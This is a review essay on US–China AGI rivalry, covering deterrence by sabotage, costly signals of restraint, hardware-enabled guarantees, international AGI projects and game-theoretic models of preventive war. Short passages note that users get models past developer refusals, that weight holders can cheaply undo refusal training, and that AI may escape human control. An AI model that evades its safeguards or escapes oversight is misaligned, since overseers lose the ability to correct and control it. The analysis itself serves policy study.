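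Mazarr also argues that the Cold War stayed cold because each side could absorb a nuclear first strike and still retaliate, so neither could gain by going first. He thinks MAIM would make the prospect of a first strike permanent, and he wants to return to the Cold War logic by making AI programmes hard to attack.

### Resilience in place of threats

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps. He thinks AI will be far ahead of humans in some fields but struggle in others, such as biology and strategic decisions, where too many causes interact. He also expects that advances will often take years to have practical effects, because laboratories must confirm discoveries and factories must build products. If he is right, there will be no single moment when one country can impose its will on the rest, and its rivals won't have an obvious point at which they must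 act.

He reports that neither side's leaders seem to expect such a moment. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. By most accounts, Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. This is decent evidence of what each side thinks now, but weaker evidence of how either would react to a sudden setback. The evidence on gradual progress is also mixed. Claude's role in Anthropic's research grew step by step, but within months, which is fast by the standards of military planning.

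Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. Under it, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and would show restraint in using new capabilities. The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure, and prepare society to withstand accidents and attacks. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for the promises to work by themselves.

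A related proposal focuses on survival instead of promises. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they evolve. They want the country to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep its options open afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down. A government that expected to survive a rival's success would have less reason to take risks to prevent it.

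The strategy depends on the country being able to survive coming second and having time to adapt. It would need some countermeasures ready before anyone knew exactly what the new weapons could do. However, RAND (2026) describes AI competition as a pentathlon, in which developing AGI is only one event and others include using AI in the armed forces and adopting it across the economy. The benefits of AI also have to exceed the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that built AGI second but used it more safely might end up better off than the winner, unless the winner had already used its lead to dominate everyone else.

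This camp conflicts most directly with MAIM over resilience, because MAIM depends on projects staying vulnerable to sabotage. Mazarr argues, as do Frelinger and Mueller, that hardening projects removes the temptation to attack them. But hardening would protect a bid for world domination as well as an ordinary AI industry, and a rival that feared such a bid more than war might attack before the hardening was finished.

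Mueller's essay for the 2025 collection therefore describes two ways of averting an attack besides defence. A government can threaten retaliation, though this works badly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. It can also offer rivals something they would not want to lose, such as transparency or a share of the technology. In the final essay, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that the leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. They think ordinary arms control would fail because the two kinds of AI now look so alike that inspectors would have to examine each country's military and economic secrets. The cartel's members would still compete, but they would have less reason to mistake a commercial project for a weapon.

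### Leaders who expect permanent subjection

The argument that rivals would compete rather than attack is weakest for a leader who believes that losing means permanent subjection. Such a leader may consider even a dangerous attack reasonable. Burdette and Demelash accept this, writing in the final version, as Clark quotes it, that such leaders "might roll the iron dice".

They attach two conditions, however. Leaders would have to expect a permanent shift in power that left them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and they would have to believe that force could prevent it without starting a general war, which could ruin them just the same. So even complete faith in the power of AGI isn't enough. A Chinese leader might be certain that an American singleton was coming and still see no attack that would both stop it and leave China standing. This is the best reply to the objection,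 although a frightened leader might persuade himself that a limited strike would stay limited.

Mazarr's argument depends more on what leaders will perceive. He expects them to see that AI is progressing gradually and unevenly, and to be reassured by this, especially since an attack would be so impractical. He grants that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, and that a sudden threshold could change everything. I doubt that governments will all interpret the evidence the same way.

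Leaders who see the same steady progress may disagree about where it is heading, and companies will influence some of them by predicting that whoever is first will have a lasting lead.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on earlier shifts in power and the spread of nuclear weapons, notes that uncertainty about what AGI will do might make the pressure to act especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear. Covert sabotage is a tempting compromise because it feels like action and doesn't require certainty. The argument that rivals would compete rather than attack is a much stronger reason to doubt missile strikes than to doubt covert sabotage.

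Clark thinks the case for telling government officials how powerful AI may become is less secure than it looks. Most people would say advisers should tell them, but the officials who are most convinced may also be the most willing to attack.

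## The view that rivals would accept a project that binds itself

A leading project might also be able to persuade its rivals not to attack. If they fear what it will do with its power, it could promise in advance to leave them alone, and arrange matters so that breaking the promise would harm the project or be impossible. Rivals who believed the promise might prefer the project's success to a war. As Mazarr conceded, promises alone would not be enough, and something else would have to make them believable.

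In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could bind itself in a way rivals would accept. They define trampling as a state using its AI to threaten another country's survival, and restraint as deciding not to, even though its AI would make trampling easy. A promise of restraint is narrow, because the United States could keep it and still take China's export markets. It would therefore do little to reassure a government that feared for its influence more than its independence.

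Proponents of this view argue that restraint is in the United States' own interest. A war with a country nearly as strong would do enormous damage to the United States even if it won, and the ability to overpower such a country may not be worth the risk. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes shaped its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory, which is a partial precedent.

Most of their measures would bind the government, because the armed forces would carry out any aggression against rivals. Foreign officials also may not distinguish much between American companies and the American state. Chinese military researchers, for example, linked American state power to the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose program AlphaGo had mastered the board game Go. A company's promise, such as OpenAI's to assist a rival that comes close to AGI first, would therefore do little to reassure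 the Chinese government about the American government.

### Four ways to pay for a promise

A rival learns very little from a costless promise, since a government planning conquest would make it too. A costly signal conveys intentions because someone with other intentions would find it too costly to send. Patell and Guest use the political scientist Kai Quek's list of four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the cost falls and in whether a state can avoid or recover it by keeping its word.

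| Signal | When the cost falls | If the state keeps its word | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty, which the government also writes into its AI models' specifications |
| Sunk cost | At once | It has still paid | Spending on research to make models obey such a specification |
| Instalment cost | Later, once or repeatedly | It still pays | Funding that research year after year |
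| Reducible cost | At once | It recovers some or all of the cost | Placing money or AI chips in escrow, where a third party holds them |

A model specification is a document that describes how a developer intends an AI to behave. If the specification included respect for sovereignty, and the training worked, the model would refuse to help destroy another state.

Rules for internal use could make such a specification harder to evade. The government could monitor any removal of the safeguard, let very few people use models without it, and follow a public procedure for changing the specification. An official who wanted an unrestricted model for an attack would have to get past several colleagues, one of whom might object or reveal the plan. Patell and Guest expect the extra burden to be minor.

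### When tomorrow's gain dwarfs today's promise

The leader makes its promise while it is one strong country among several, but has to keep that promise when it may be powerful enough to do as it likes. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. A sum that is huge by today's standards might matter little to a country whose economy AI had transformed, and the leader might gain more from dominating the world than it would lose from any penalty its rivals could arrange.

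This problem is worst for sunk costs. Suppose that a preventive war would do the leader 30 units of harm, and that dominating its rivals would be worth 100 to an aggressive government but nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 30 to avert the war. The aggressive government would accept up to 130, because averting the war would also let it go on to dominate. The aggressive government will therefore accept any sunk cost that the restrained one will, so a rival that sees the leader bear such a cost learns nothing about which kind of government it faces. In game theory terms, there is no separating equilibrium, an outcome in which the two kinds of government behave differently and so reveal which they are. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

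Tying hands doesn't have to reveal which kind of government the leader is. A large enough penalty for breaking the promise would make even an aggressive government keep it. If V is the value of dominance to that government and m is the penalty, it keeps its word when

V ≤ m.

With the numbers above, the penalty would have to be at least 100, and it is hard to see who would impose it. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign enemy, especially if the deception paid off. Other governments usually punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the state that broke it, but a state that dominated them would have little reason to care. It would still lose its good name and have to rule as a tyrant, which Patell and Guest think is a real penalty but probably too small.

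Escrow is more promising because it depends on neither voters nor foreign opinion, but it has three practical difficulties. First, if the third party returned the assets on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then and attack the next day. Second, a sum that Congress would approve today might be too small to matter later. Patell and Guest wonder about using prized historical artefacts, which AI would not make more plentiful. Third, an American government strong enough to overpower its rivals might also be strong enough to take its property back.

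AI chips would avoid some of this. The United States could house many of them in a country it had little control over and use them remotely for as long as it liked. If the United States attacked somebody, the host could seize or destroy the chips, so the United States would have to strike the host and the victim together. Losing the chips would also harm the AI itself, not just American wealth, if they made up a large share of the computing power an attack would need.

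### When leaders change

A government's intentions can change, though standard models of signalling treat them as fixed. Voters replace presidents, presidents replace generals, and people who never wanted to dominate the world may want to once they can. Patell and Guest call this the type-shift problem, because game theorists refer to a player's hidden intentions as its type.

They express it in a formula. Let p be the probability that a restrained government turns aggressive before it has its decisive advantage, c the cost of a preventive war to the rival, and L what the rival would lose if the leader trampled it. The rival holds back only if

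p ≤ c / L.

If the rival considers war 30% as bad as subjection, it will tolerate up to a 30% chance that the leader changes its mind. If it considers war only 10% as bad, it will tolerate up to a 10% chance. A foreign ministry that expected two presidential elections before superintelligence arrived might easily put the chance above 10%, however much it trusted the current president.

Regular diplomacy could lower p by letting each side renew its assurances and notice when the other's aims were changing. The president could also lower p by giving senior military posts to people with a record of caring about sovereignty, although nobody has shown that they behave well with that much power.

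Law is harder to change than personnel, and Congress could require presidents to consult it before any first strike, meaning an attack intended to prevent or severely limit retaliation. It would have to draft the requirement carefully, because an AI-run cyberattack might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours. Such an attack could fall outside the terms of a 2014 bill on consulting Congress, which covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

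Congress could also require fuller reports about Special Access Programs, the arrangements under which the Pentagon keeps its most sensitive weapons secret. Patell and Guest acknowledge that this might backfire, because a new rule about AI-derived weapons could suggest to a foreign government that such weapons were on the way.

### Putting the attack out of reach

A foreclosure guarantee is an act that makes trampling extremely difficult or impossible. If rivals were sure that the leader had given one, they would no longer have to care what the leader wanted, or who would be president in five years. For instance, developers might remove the AI's ability to design decisive weapons, or make it refuse such requests even from its own government.

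Patell and Guest see four difficulties:

- Developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably. Users have repeatedly found ways to get models to do what their developers had forbidden.
- Rivals would have to be confident about every powerful model they knew of, and also that there were no secret ones. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse.
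- An AI that never touched weapons might still make discoveries that engineers could turn into weapons. Blocking those as well would mean giving up a good deal of useful science.
- A safe model might help to build an unsafe successor. To prevent this, it would have to refuse to work on any successor that lacked the same guarantee, and so would every later generation. If developers could make a principle last that long, they could do the same with a mistaken or malicious one, and they would lose some of their ability to correct the AI.

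Hardware might be easier to trust than training. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with a second processor that produces verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. Two hostile blocs could each design and make a version of this processor. Everything would pass through both versions, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each bloc could then rely on its own processor without trusting the other's. They would still need a tamper-proof case that both accepted, perhaps one bloc's case inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie suggest that security might then add 10% to the cost of a chip instead of 5%.

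The technology may be several years away, and a determined leader could try to stockpile chips without the extra processor. But the technology shows how a state could bind itself in a way that doesn't depend on its good faith.

Patell and Guest discuss two more speculative ideas. Active shields, which the engineer Eric Drexler described in 1987, are weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. The United States would need to convert a large part of its arsenal to them, and the weapons would have to distinguish a real attack from one their own operators had faked. A missile that disabled itself on crossing a border would be simpler, since it would only need to detect its location.

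The other idea, automatic degradation, would damage some of the United States' own assets if it launched a first strike, perhaps by cutting the power to its military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a milder version, in which United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to stop them. A false alarm could be disastrous, and an enemy would have a strong reason to cause one. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits today, and they are not sure that it should.

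### How much reassurance would be enough

The hardest case is a rival that is certain the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage and will want to use it to trample others. Patell and Guest conclude that making a credible commitment to such a rival would be difficult, but might be possible with a great deal of political effort and some technical breakthroughs. They add that the measures they describe would probably not reassure it completely.

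They are more hopeful about rivals who are unsure. A foreign government might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to trample others. Suppose the rival would tolerate a 30% chance of being trampled and gives the United States only a 40% chance of gaining the advantage. By the formula above, it would hold back as long as it put the chance that a dominant United States would trample it at 75% or less. A modest set of laws, rules and assurances could be enough to persuade such a rival to hold back. If the rival expected to catch up eventually, those commitments would need to last only until then.

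Restraint therefore works best on the governments that were already least likely to attack. It may still be worthwhile. Burdette and Demelash expect preventive attacks mainly from leaders who feel sure of what AGI will bring, and visible restraint might keep a nervous leader from becoming one of them. But the argument is almost entirely theoretical. Patell and Guest offer no historical case in which a state close to supremacy persuaded a frightened rival to let it proceed.

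### Agreement before deployment

The discussion so far has assumed that the leader alone decides how to bind itself, but rivals might prefer to negotiate the terms. A government with strong evidence that a rival state will probably be able to deploy advanced AI within two years could accept the deployment, try to reach an agreement beforehand, or threaten the rival with sanctions, sabotage or force. This choice is known as the rival AI deployment problem.

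Great powers have occasionally accepted a loss of position. Britain gave way to the United States as the leading power in the twentieth century, and the Soviet Union ended without a major war. But a government that simply accepts a rival's deployment also accepts whatever safety standards and purposes the rival has chosen. Threats risk escalation and may only delay a determined state. The case for an agreement before deployment is mostly that these two options look worse.

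Such an agreement would need at least two parts. The first would forbid anyone to deploy the AI until its developers could show that it would do what they intended. Most governments could accept this in principle, because hardly anyone gains from an AI that nobody controls. The second would set the AI's purpose. Medical research and clean energy would draw few objections, but basic physics research might lead to new weapons. Even a mandate to prevent global catastrophes would be contentious, because the AI could hardly carry it out without surveillance and some interference in other countries' armed forces.

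The parties would then have to enforce the agreement. Each might get the power to block or halt the other's largest computing jobs, much as nuclear weapons have locks that prevent unauthorised firing. It is unclear whether such arrangements would reassure governments enough. The leader would also need a reason to sign, and the most obvious one is fear of what its rivals would do if it refused.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the leader has a better reason for restraint. They argue that anyone who believes superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage should also expect a race to bring war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and damage to liberal democracy. If so, the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers joint restraint to a race and will race only if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each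 side would do better by racing, whatever the other did.

The difference affects whether rivals would tolerate the project, because states in a trust dilemma mostly need reassurance about each other, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each would cheat as soon as it safely could. But the situation is a trust dilemma only for a leader that takes those dangers seriously. A leader confident that it can control its AI and win quickly without a war will still prefer victory to joint restraint.

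The most demanding proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), calls for a halt on building superintelligence until development is safe. The main reason is the danger that AI will escape human control, but a halt would also reduce the danger of conflict between states. Rivals would have to trust the leader not to build a superintelligence in secret, but they would not have to trust it with a finished one. The halt would postpone the question of who should hold superintelligence until development became safe.

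### Giving rivals a share

The most detailed recent plan for giving rivals a stake in the leading project is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, an international body that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN because the main uses of AGI will probably be commercial.

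Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making advanced chips. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and whether to deploy it, would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought hopes to get most of the benefits of an international project by giving other countries real influence over only a few decisions.

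The plan also has physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

Countries outside the project that stopped training frontier models would receive cheap but restricted access to the AI, the right to trade in AI products, some of the equity, and a commitment that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

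The offer looks much better for Japan than for China. Japan would have a kill switch and a meaningful vote. China could join, and Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make that easier. But the founders would together hold 67% of the equity, just enough to pass even a major decision over everyone else's objections. China would get a promise, some income, and the hope that America's allies would refuse to help trample it. This might be enough for a Chinese government that was already unsure whether to resist, but it does little about the hardest case. The comparison with Intelsat is also only partly reassuring, because Intelsat's smaller members risked nothing worse than a bad deal on telephone calls.

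Forethought's earlier *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines a simpler merger, in which American and allied companies would combine their work in a single project. It finds that this could calm or alarm outsiders. Pooling computing power might lengthen America's lead, giving it time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might speed up, merge its own projects, try harder to steal the model weights, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Forethought's best guess is that the race with China would probably intensify, but it calls the overall effect very unclear.

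Forethought worries more about concentrated power. Several companies can expose one another's misconduct, and competition pushes them to sell their best systems to others. A single project close to the government would have less reason to sell, and fewer people who understood the technology would be watching it. Its founders could write checks and balances into its charter, but Forethought asks what would stop the project "from ignoring the checks and balances once it has huge amounts of power". It tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good.

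Forethought suggests preventing any project from gaining a decisive lead. Governments could require the leading project to sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best, and to sell other projects the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best. If these rules worked, rivals would need to rely less on promises about what the winner would do, because there might be no outright winner. The rules would do little for China, however, unless the United States were willing to sell to Chinese companies too.

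### Promises that nobody could enforce

Rivals have little reason to believe a group that can safely break its promises, and superintelligence might make breaking them very safe. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and rule out trust between rivals. Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility that rivals can earn trust through restraint. The objection is fair, because the example of Russia involves only a bare assurance, the weakest kind of promise. It doesn't show how Russia would react if a neutral country could switch off half of America's AI chips.

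The proposed pledges, trustworthy appointees and consultation with Congress would work only while the leader still cared about its reputation, its laws or its neighbours, so the objection is strong against them. Chips on foreign soil, jointly made processors and shared kill switches would limit what the leader could do whether it cared or not. They answer the objection if they are in place before the leader becomes too strong to need its rivals' consent, and if it cannot build a second system without them. Governments would also find these measures the hardest to accept.

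Even if rivals fully trusted the leader's intentions, the leader could still lose control of its AI. A specification that requires a model to respect sovereignty doesn't help if the model doesn't follow it. Unlike a promise to respect others' sovereignty, agreements on safety before deployment, or on a halt, address this danger.

Threats and restraint may work better together than either would alone. Fear of sabotage could persuade a leader to put its chips in escrow, and its restraint would then give rivals a reason not to carry out the threat. But a threatened government also has reasons to hide and fortify its project, and it cannot do that while showing the world its restraint.

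A leader that bound itself tightly enough to satisfy a frightened rival might no longer be building a singleton. Bostrom's definition requires a singleton to be able to prevent every challenge to its position, and the United States could not do that if China could disable America's AI at any time. If all the major powers shared the power to disable the AI, the singleton would be their coalition. An American government that kept complete control and merely promised to be kind would still be a singleton, but its rivals would have no assurance beyond that promise.

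## A simple model of when to stop a rival project

People who expect rivals to attack, to compete or to accept a deal mostly disagree about five quantities, and a short formula helps to separate them. The formula is an original illustration. It comes from none of the works discussed here, and all its numbers are invented. (Its letters don't carry over from the earlier inequalities.)

A rival is watching the leading project and must decide whether to intervene, by anything from a cyberattack to an air strike. It has to estimate:

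- q, the chance that the project will bring dominance if nobody interferes;
- h, the chance that this dominance then ruins the rival, because the leader either abuses it or loses control of the AI;
- s, the chance that an intervention stops the project;
- L, what the rival would lose if it were ruined;
- C, the cost of intervening, including retaliation, whether or not it works.

If the rival does nothing, it can expect to lose q × h × L on average. Intervening removes a share s of that loss, so it pays if

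q × h × s × L > C.

| Estimates | Loss averted | Cost | Does intervening pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.4, h = 0.5, s = 0.5, L = 100, C = 5 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| The same, but q = 0.15 | 3.75 | 5 | No |
| The same, but h = 0.2 | 4 | 5 | No |
| The same, but s = 0.2 | 4 | 5 | No |
| The same, but C = 12 | 10 | 12 | No |

Each of these changes alone reverses the decision, so two advisers who disagree about only one value can give a government opposite advice. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect sabotage because they think q and h are high and some kinds of sabotage have a low C. Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, implies a low q. Mazarr thinks s is low and C is high, and Patell and Guest look for ways to lower h. We need evidence from outside the model to determine how high governments actually put q and whether they could get a useful s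 at a bearable C.

The formula also shows that a promise of restraint may not prevent intervention. With the other numbers as in the first row, intervening is the better choice whenever h is above 0.25. A rival that sees more than a 25% chance of the leader losing control of its AI would therefore have reason to intervene even if it fully believed the leader's promise to leave it alone.

Each weapon a government could use has its own s and C. Suppose a covert cyberattack has a 10% chance of working and costs 1, while a missile strike has a 60% chance and costs 30. With q at 0.4 and h at 0.5, the cyberattack averts an expected loss of 2 and is worth trying, but the strike averts only 12, which is less than its cost. If the leader is instead certain of both dominance and ruin, the same cyberattack averts 10 and the same strike averts 60, making the strike the better choice by a wide margin.

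Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that defences deter an attacker only if it has something to lose by attacking. If it has almost nothing to lose, it may as well try, however poor its chances. In the cyberattack example, the leader would have to push s below 5% to deter its rival. A threat to retaliate in kind wouldn't add much to C either, because a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI industry to destroy a better one.

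Mueller also suggests that China might not want to attack, because it could let the Americans reach AGI first, learn from their work by espionage, and expect to put the technology to better use. An attack would then destroy something China hoped to copy, which raises C. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI owned by a private company, which lowers q.

### Acting now or waiting a year

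A rival can also wait. Suppose a year of spying would reveal whether the project is a real threat (q = 0.8) or not (q = 0), and the two are equally likely. The average q is still 0.4, so acting now is still worth 10 − 5 = 5.

If the rival waits, it will find half the time that it has nothing to fear, and will save the cost of an attack. The drawback is that the project may become harder to stop. If s falls only from 0.5 to 0.45, waiting is worth

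½ × (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.45 × 100 − 5) = 6.5,

which is better than acting now. If s falls to 0.3, waiting is worth only 3.5. The two choices are equal when s falls to 0.375.

A leader that starts to harden its project can therefore cause a rival that would have waited to attack early. The example assumes that the project can't succeed while the rival waits. If a dangerous project has more than about a 23% chance of getting beyond the rival's reach within the year, waiting becomes the worse choice even in the favourable case, where s falls only to 0.45.

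### Why the leader can't simply buy its rival off

The formula leaves out bargaining. In the first example, the rival gains 5 by attacking and the leader would presumably lose much more, so the leader should be willing to offer its rival concessions worth more than 5 not to attack. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions there is some settlement both sides would prefer to war, because war is risky and destroys part of what they are fighting over. This raises the question of why rational states ever fight.

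Fearon's two main answers are private information and commitment problems. A state knows its own strength and resolve better than its enemy does, and has a reason to exaggerate them, so the two may disagree about what settlement would be fair. They may also reject a settlement that suits both because one of them couldn't be trusted to keep it.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies both answers to superintelligence. Satellites can show how large a data centre is, but not which algorithms are running in it. The essay treats commitment as the more serious problem because a dominant state could safely break its word, which is much the same reason Patell and Guest give. Most of the essay's pessimism comes from its author's personal estimate that a state that develops superintelligence alone is more than 50% likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

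The political scientist Robert Powell worked out how large a shift in power has to be before it leads to war. In a model from Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, two states divide something valuable between them year after year. War would destroy a fraction d of its value and give the rest to the winner. One state is rising, and its chance of winning a war will soon increase by Δ. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state is sure to prefer war now when

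Δ × (1 − d) > d.

Suppose war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake. The declining state then attacks if it expects its chance of victory to fall by more than 25 percentage points, say from 50% today to 10% once the rising state has AGI. The rising state would like to prevent the attack by making concessions, but it can only concede so much this year. It would have to keep making concessions for many years, and both sides know that it will stop once it is strong.

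The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Powell extends a model of Fearon's in which states bargain over territory that itself brings military power, such as a mountain pass. The states can adjust peacefully to a series of small shifts, because each one calls for only a small concession, but the same total change in one jump can leave one of them better off fighting. If AI progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects, a large change in the balance of power might therefore happen without war.

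Because Δ can't exceed 1, no shift in power can satisfy the inequality if war would destroy half or more of what is at stake. Powell wasn't concerned with this consequence, but it is reassuring. A full nuclear war would surely destroy that much, so only a limited attack, with a low d, could make sense.

But Powell assumes that war will be just as destructive after the shift. The weakened state keeps something because the stronger one would have to fight a destructive war to take it. If superintelligence let the winner take everything with almost no losses, and the winner wanted to, the loser would keep nothing. The loser would then be better off fighting even a terrible war now, provided it had some chance of winning and something would be left. Fearon's later claim that nuclear weapons will still deter an AGI-armed enemy matters here because it implies that conquest will still bring heavy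 losses.

Powell also doubts that wars always come from ignorance. In the 1930s Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted, and made concessions partly to find out. It became more willing to fight as it grew more certain. A few days before the war, the Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. A rival that learns more about the leading project may likewise conclude that it has to attack.

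### Attacks on projects that don't exist

The example of waiting assumed that spying would uncover the truth. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, consider what happens when it may not. They observe that most large, rapid shifts in power result from a decision to invest in weapons, which a state can hide, rather than from economic growth alone. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and there is peace. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to finish in secret, before anyone can stop it. Its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

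Their most surprising result is that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that wasn't arming. An effective threat deters most states from starting a secret programme, but innocent states still sometimes look suspicious.

As an invented example, suppose a government sees worrying signs in 80% of states with a secret programme and 20% of those without one, and attacks whenever it sees them. If a quarter of states have a programme, about 43% of its attacks will be mistakes. If fear of attack reduces the share of states with a programme to a tenth, there will be fewer attacks, but 69% of them will be mistakes.

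Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. The danger of attacking an innocent target may be greater with AI, because a data centre training a commercial chatbot can look much like one training an AI meant for world domination. Their theory supports one part of MAIM, since it implies that a threat of attack keeps the peace when rivals can see what each other is building. It also suggests that if governments made sabotage more effective without making projects easier to observe, they would sabotage more innocent projects for each guilty one.

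### Two games that differ by one number

In the model so far, only the rival has a choice, but if both the United States and China could build superintelligence, both have to choose. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma has the following payoffs, with the American payoff first.

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

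(In their own table, if one reads it in the usual order, the state that holds back alone gets 2 and the one that races gets 0. This contradicts their description of the game, so the two numbers are the other way round here.)

Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable here, because neither country gains by changing course alone. Raising the payoff for racing alone from 2 to 12 produces a prisoner's dilemma.

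| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **United States races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual racing is now the only stable outcome, although it leaves each country with 1 instead of 10.

Katzke and Futerman give racing alone a low payoff because they think the race itself would ruin most of what the winner hoped to gain, partly because of how rivals would react. If China can spy on an American project, it can keep up, and the United States gains little. If China can't spy on the project, it may attack. They think the United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might conceal its progress, but an enormous project is hard to hide. Or China might expect to win, but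 that requires a race so close that neither side has time for safety.

This argument omits a fourth possibility, that China understands the danger but concludes that no attack is worthwhile. Mazarr expects this outcome. A low s or a high C would remove much of the risk of war from Katzke and Futerman's case, but their two other dangers, loss of control and damage to democracy, would remain.

They also argue that verification needn't be perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. With their payoffs, the United States should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that China will. But this threshold depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, the United States would need to be more than 50% confident, even though the payoff for mutual restraint would be the same. In one of their examples, distrust leads the United States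 to build a superintelligence despite seeing a 10% risk of losing control of it, because it thinks holding back means a 20% chance that China will build one.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Root (2026), starts from the opposite assumption. Root models the United States and China in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Root then adds decisive "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the situation less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes risks that build up for everyone, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous capabilities.

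Repetition often has the opposite effect in game theory, encouraging cooperation because players who meet again can punish each other for cheating. But that threat is weak when one player might win permanently in the next round.

Root therefore disagrees with Katzke and Futerman less than their equilibria suggest. They differ in how much of the shared danger they assume falls on a state that goes ahead alone. In Root's early games, that state can enjoy its gains. Katzke and Futerman assume from the start that the race would endanger the winner too, and Root's last game is closer to that assumption. But Root concludes more cautiously that the added risks "could" create the conditions for cooperation.

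### How large the shared danger has to be

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a model, built for RAND, that includes both games and favours neither. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated programme, and exactly one of them reaches AGI. The winner receives A and the other country receives B. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added danger of war, misuse or loss of control.

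A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expected winnings. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than c, and a coordination game, also called the trust dilemma, if it is less. For example, if A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.2, the gain is 18, so the countries face a prisoner's dilemma only if c is below 18.

| A country's expected payoff | Both go slowly | It accelerates alone | It goes slowly alone | Both accelerate |
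|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 10 | 70 | 78 | 42 | 60 |
| c = 25 | 70 | 63 | 27 | 45 |

When c is 10, accelerating alone beats mutual caution. When c is 25, it doesn't.

Even past that threshold, these payoffs mean a country should go slowly only if the chance that the other will too is greater than the gain divided by c. With a gain of 18 and a c of 25, the chance must exceed 72%, far above the 11% in Katzke and Futerman's table. If c were 50, it would have to exceed 36%. Two governments could therefore agree that racing is dangerous for both and still need a good deal of evidence about each other before either slowed down.

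Abraham and colleagues also model a repeated game, in which the countries earn something from ordinary AI progress each round until AGI arrives. Suppose c is 10, so that the single-round game is a prisoner's dilemma, and each country must choose one speed and keep to it. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round, mutual caution is stable as long as it earns a country about 0.9 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, caution must earn 8 more. An agreement would therefore be easier to keep while AGI seems distant. But even an advantage of 0.9 may be hard to reach, because a country that accelerates alone would usually expect better products and higher earnings before AGI arrives.

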